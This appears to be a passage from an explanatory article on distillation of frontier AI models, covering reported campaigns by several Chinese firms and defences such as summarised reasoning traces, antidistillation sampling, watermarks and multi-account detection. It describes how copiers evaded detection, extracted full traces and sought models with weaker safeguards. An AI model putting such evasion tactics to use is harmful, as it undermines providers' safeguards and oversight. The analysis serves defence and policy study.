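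That account, from February 2026, accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The average is

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A programmer who uses Claude every day could reach that number within weeks. The number varied widely between accounts, but the average suggests that many of them would not have stood out by volume.

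Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, using clues that don't appear in the text of the model's answers. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

### The campaigns since February

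Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges it attributes to five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

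Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 per account per day, which is easy to notice. Moonshot's traffic was much less conspicuous. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day if it used them all.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi models, while Moonshot forwarded their questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In such a case, even the pattern of prompts reveals little about the copying, because ordinary people wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

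The counts don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The attributions also rest on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News International, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had reached the models through third parties that hid the source of the requests.

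Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focuses less on China and attributes distillation attempts on Google's models to companies and researchers around the world. In one campaign, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

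On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web, the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop reports that the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

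Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies may have relied on evidence from the American companies, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

### A standard technique or theft?

Distillation is not itself illegal and is also common outside China, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, so unauthorised distillation can breach their contracts. Anthropic alleges that the services that resell access pay with stolen cards or use stolen API keys, which is a separate and more serious matter.

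American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said that month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

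People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner similarly told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't be used to steal a whole model.

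Javaheri and colleagues' results fit the second view somewhat better, because distillation helped most as preparation for further training, which a company has to do with its own computers and expertise. But their models were small, and they did not study any of the accused companies. A direct answer would require retraining one of the Chinese models without the distilled data.

### Summaries in place of reasoning traces

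OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the whole text. The summary may leave out the step that explains why an agent deleted a file or where a calculation went wrong. Summaries also have a benefit unrelated to theft: they can remove passwords and other secrets that a model repeats while reasoning.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how well summaries protect a model from being copied. They trained one small student on a teacher's full traces and another on material based only on summaries and final answers. The second student did worse immediately after distillation, but after both had gone through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of mathematics problems. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Summaries therefore seem to make copying more work for a rival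 without preventing it.

A provider could remove more information from its model's answers, but they have to remain useful. Leaving steps out of a proof harms both a mathematician who asks for it and a rival who wants to teach a student model to write proofs, because both need all the steps.

Some companies have also obtained full traces despite the summaries. Anthropic responded by preventing new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. This blocks a common technique, but it also gives honest developers less flexibility to correct or shorten earlier parts of a long conversation.

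### Answers that teach less

A provider can also change how the model picks its words, so that the answers remain useful to readers but make poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known method. At its simplest, the method replaces the teacher's probability p for each possible next token with

q = p × e^(λΔ) / Z

Δ estimates how much training on that token would reduce a student's performance on a chosen task. λ sets the weight of this estimate, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

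The provider doesn't know what student a rival will train, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in model. It copies the stand-in and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, because training on that token would push a student in the same direction.

Suppose the teacher would choose "so" with a probability of 60% and "hence" with 40%, and the values of Δ are −1 and +1, respectively. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 36% for "so" and 64% for "hence". The change does not harm the reader here, but over a long calculation, many such small changes can lead the teacher to a wrong answer.

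In one of Savani and colleagues' tests on mathematics, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems while the student ended up worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%. According to Libon and colleagues' summary of the milder settings, the student loses about 40% of its accuracy and the teacher loses about 20%.

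This is a serious drawback for ordinary users, who would all get worse answers. The protection can also be partly undone. Libon and colleagues found that simple tidying of the collected answers restored a significant part of the student's accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of the method, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students taught under the first two were almost as good as a student taught without the defence. Only the third did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher too poor to sell. The researchers think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

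Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance, but it does not describe them. A provider could alter answers only for suspicious accounts, so that fewer customers get worse answers. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, which seems harder to justify than an open refusal.

### Watermarks that might survive in a student

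A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to a model's text. For example, the software could use a secret rule to split the vocabulary in half at each step and make tokens from one half slightly more likely. Readers wouldn't notice, but anyone with the rule could count the favoured tokens.

About 500 of every 1,000 tokens in ordinary text would come from the favoured half. If we treat the tokens as independent, the probability of getting at least 600 by chance would be less than one in a billion. A student trained on watermarked answers might inherit a weaker preference, such as 51%. The provider would then need about 100,000 tokens of the student's output for equally strong evidence, and could collect them cheaply if the student were on public sale.

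Watermarks can't prevent copying. Libon and colleagues classify them as a way to identify distilled material afterwards. The effect on ordinary users can be small, because a weak preference for certain words changes few words that matter, though program code and exact figures leave less room for it.

The watermark may not last long enough to be useful. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing often destroys watermarks, and rival developers may rewrite answers for reasons other than removing a watermark. According to Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in a 2024 project, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Translation replaces nearly every word, so a pattern in o1's choice of tokens would probably disappear from the translated half.

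Even a clear match would not prove intent, because people publish chatbot answers on websites, and a developer who trains on web data will include some of them without ever querying the teacher model. To prove deliberate distillation, the provider would also need account records.

### Limits on accounts, and who gets caught by them

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make. It works against a rival with one account, but a limit of 100 exchanges a day would still have allowed 24,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges in under a week. Some honest customers, such as a company that sorts thousands of support emails, would reach that limit within hours.

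Providers therefore look for groups of related accounts. Anthropic uses metadata to identify accounts run by reselling services and tries to trace them to an organisation, so that it can act against the whole group. It also has classifiers that detect distillation requests, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies. The White House also announced plans in April 2026 to share intelligence with them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

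These measures can stop some copying and produce evidence for a later dispute. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Javaheri and colleagues judge from the public reports that checks across many requests have mostly detected campaigns after the fact. They still consider such checks the most promising direction for research, because a single request gives a provider so little evidence.

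Checks for distillation can harm honest customers whose activity looks suspicious. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to a distillation campaign, and its check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 4,500 real cases and about 10,000 honest customers, so only 31% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. At that precision, it is tolerable to ask flagged customers to verify their identity, but not to ban them immediately. Toner warned senators that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. The records needed to compare accounts also create a privacy risk.

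Account checks miss some copying because the copier doesn't always need to send the questions itself. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude.

### When the copied skill is itself restricted

A content check can hinder distillation if the rival wants something the policy already forbids. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable but gave up because the model's strict safeguards against such requests degraded the attempt so much. Fable also refuses some requests from professionals who defend computer systems. That may be acceptable in a field this dangerous, but it would not be for harmless topics.

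Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those models had weaker safeguards.
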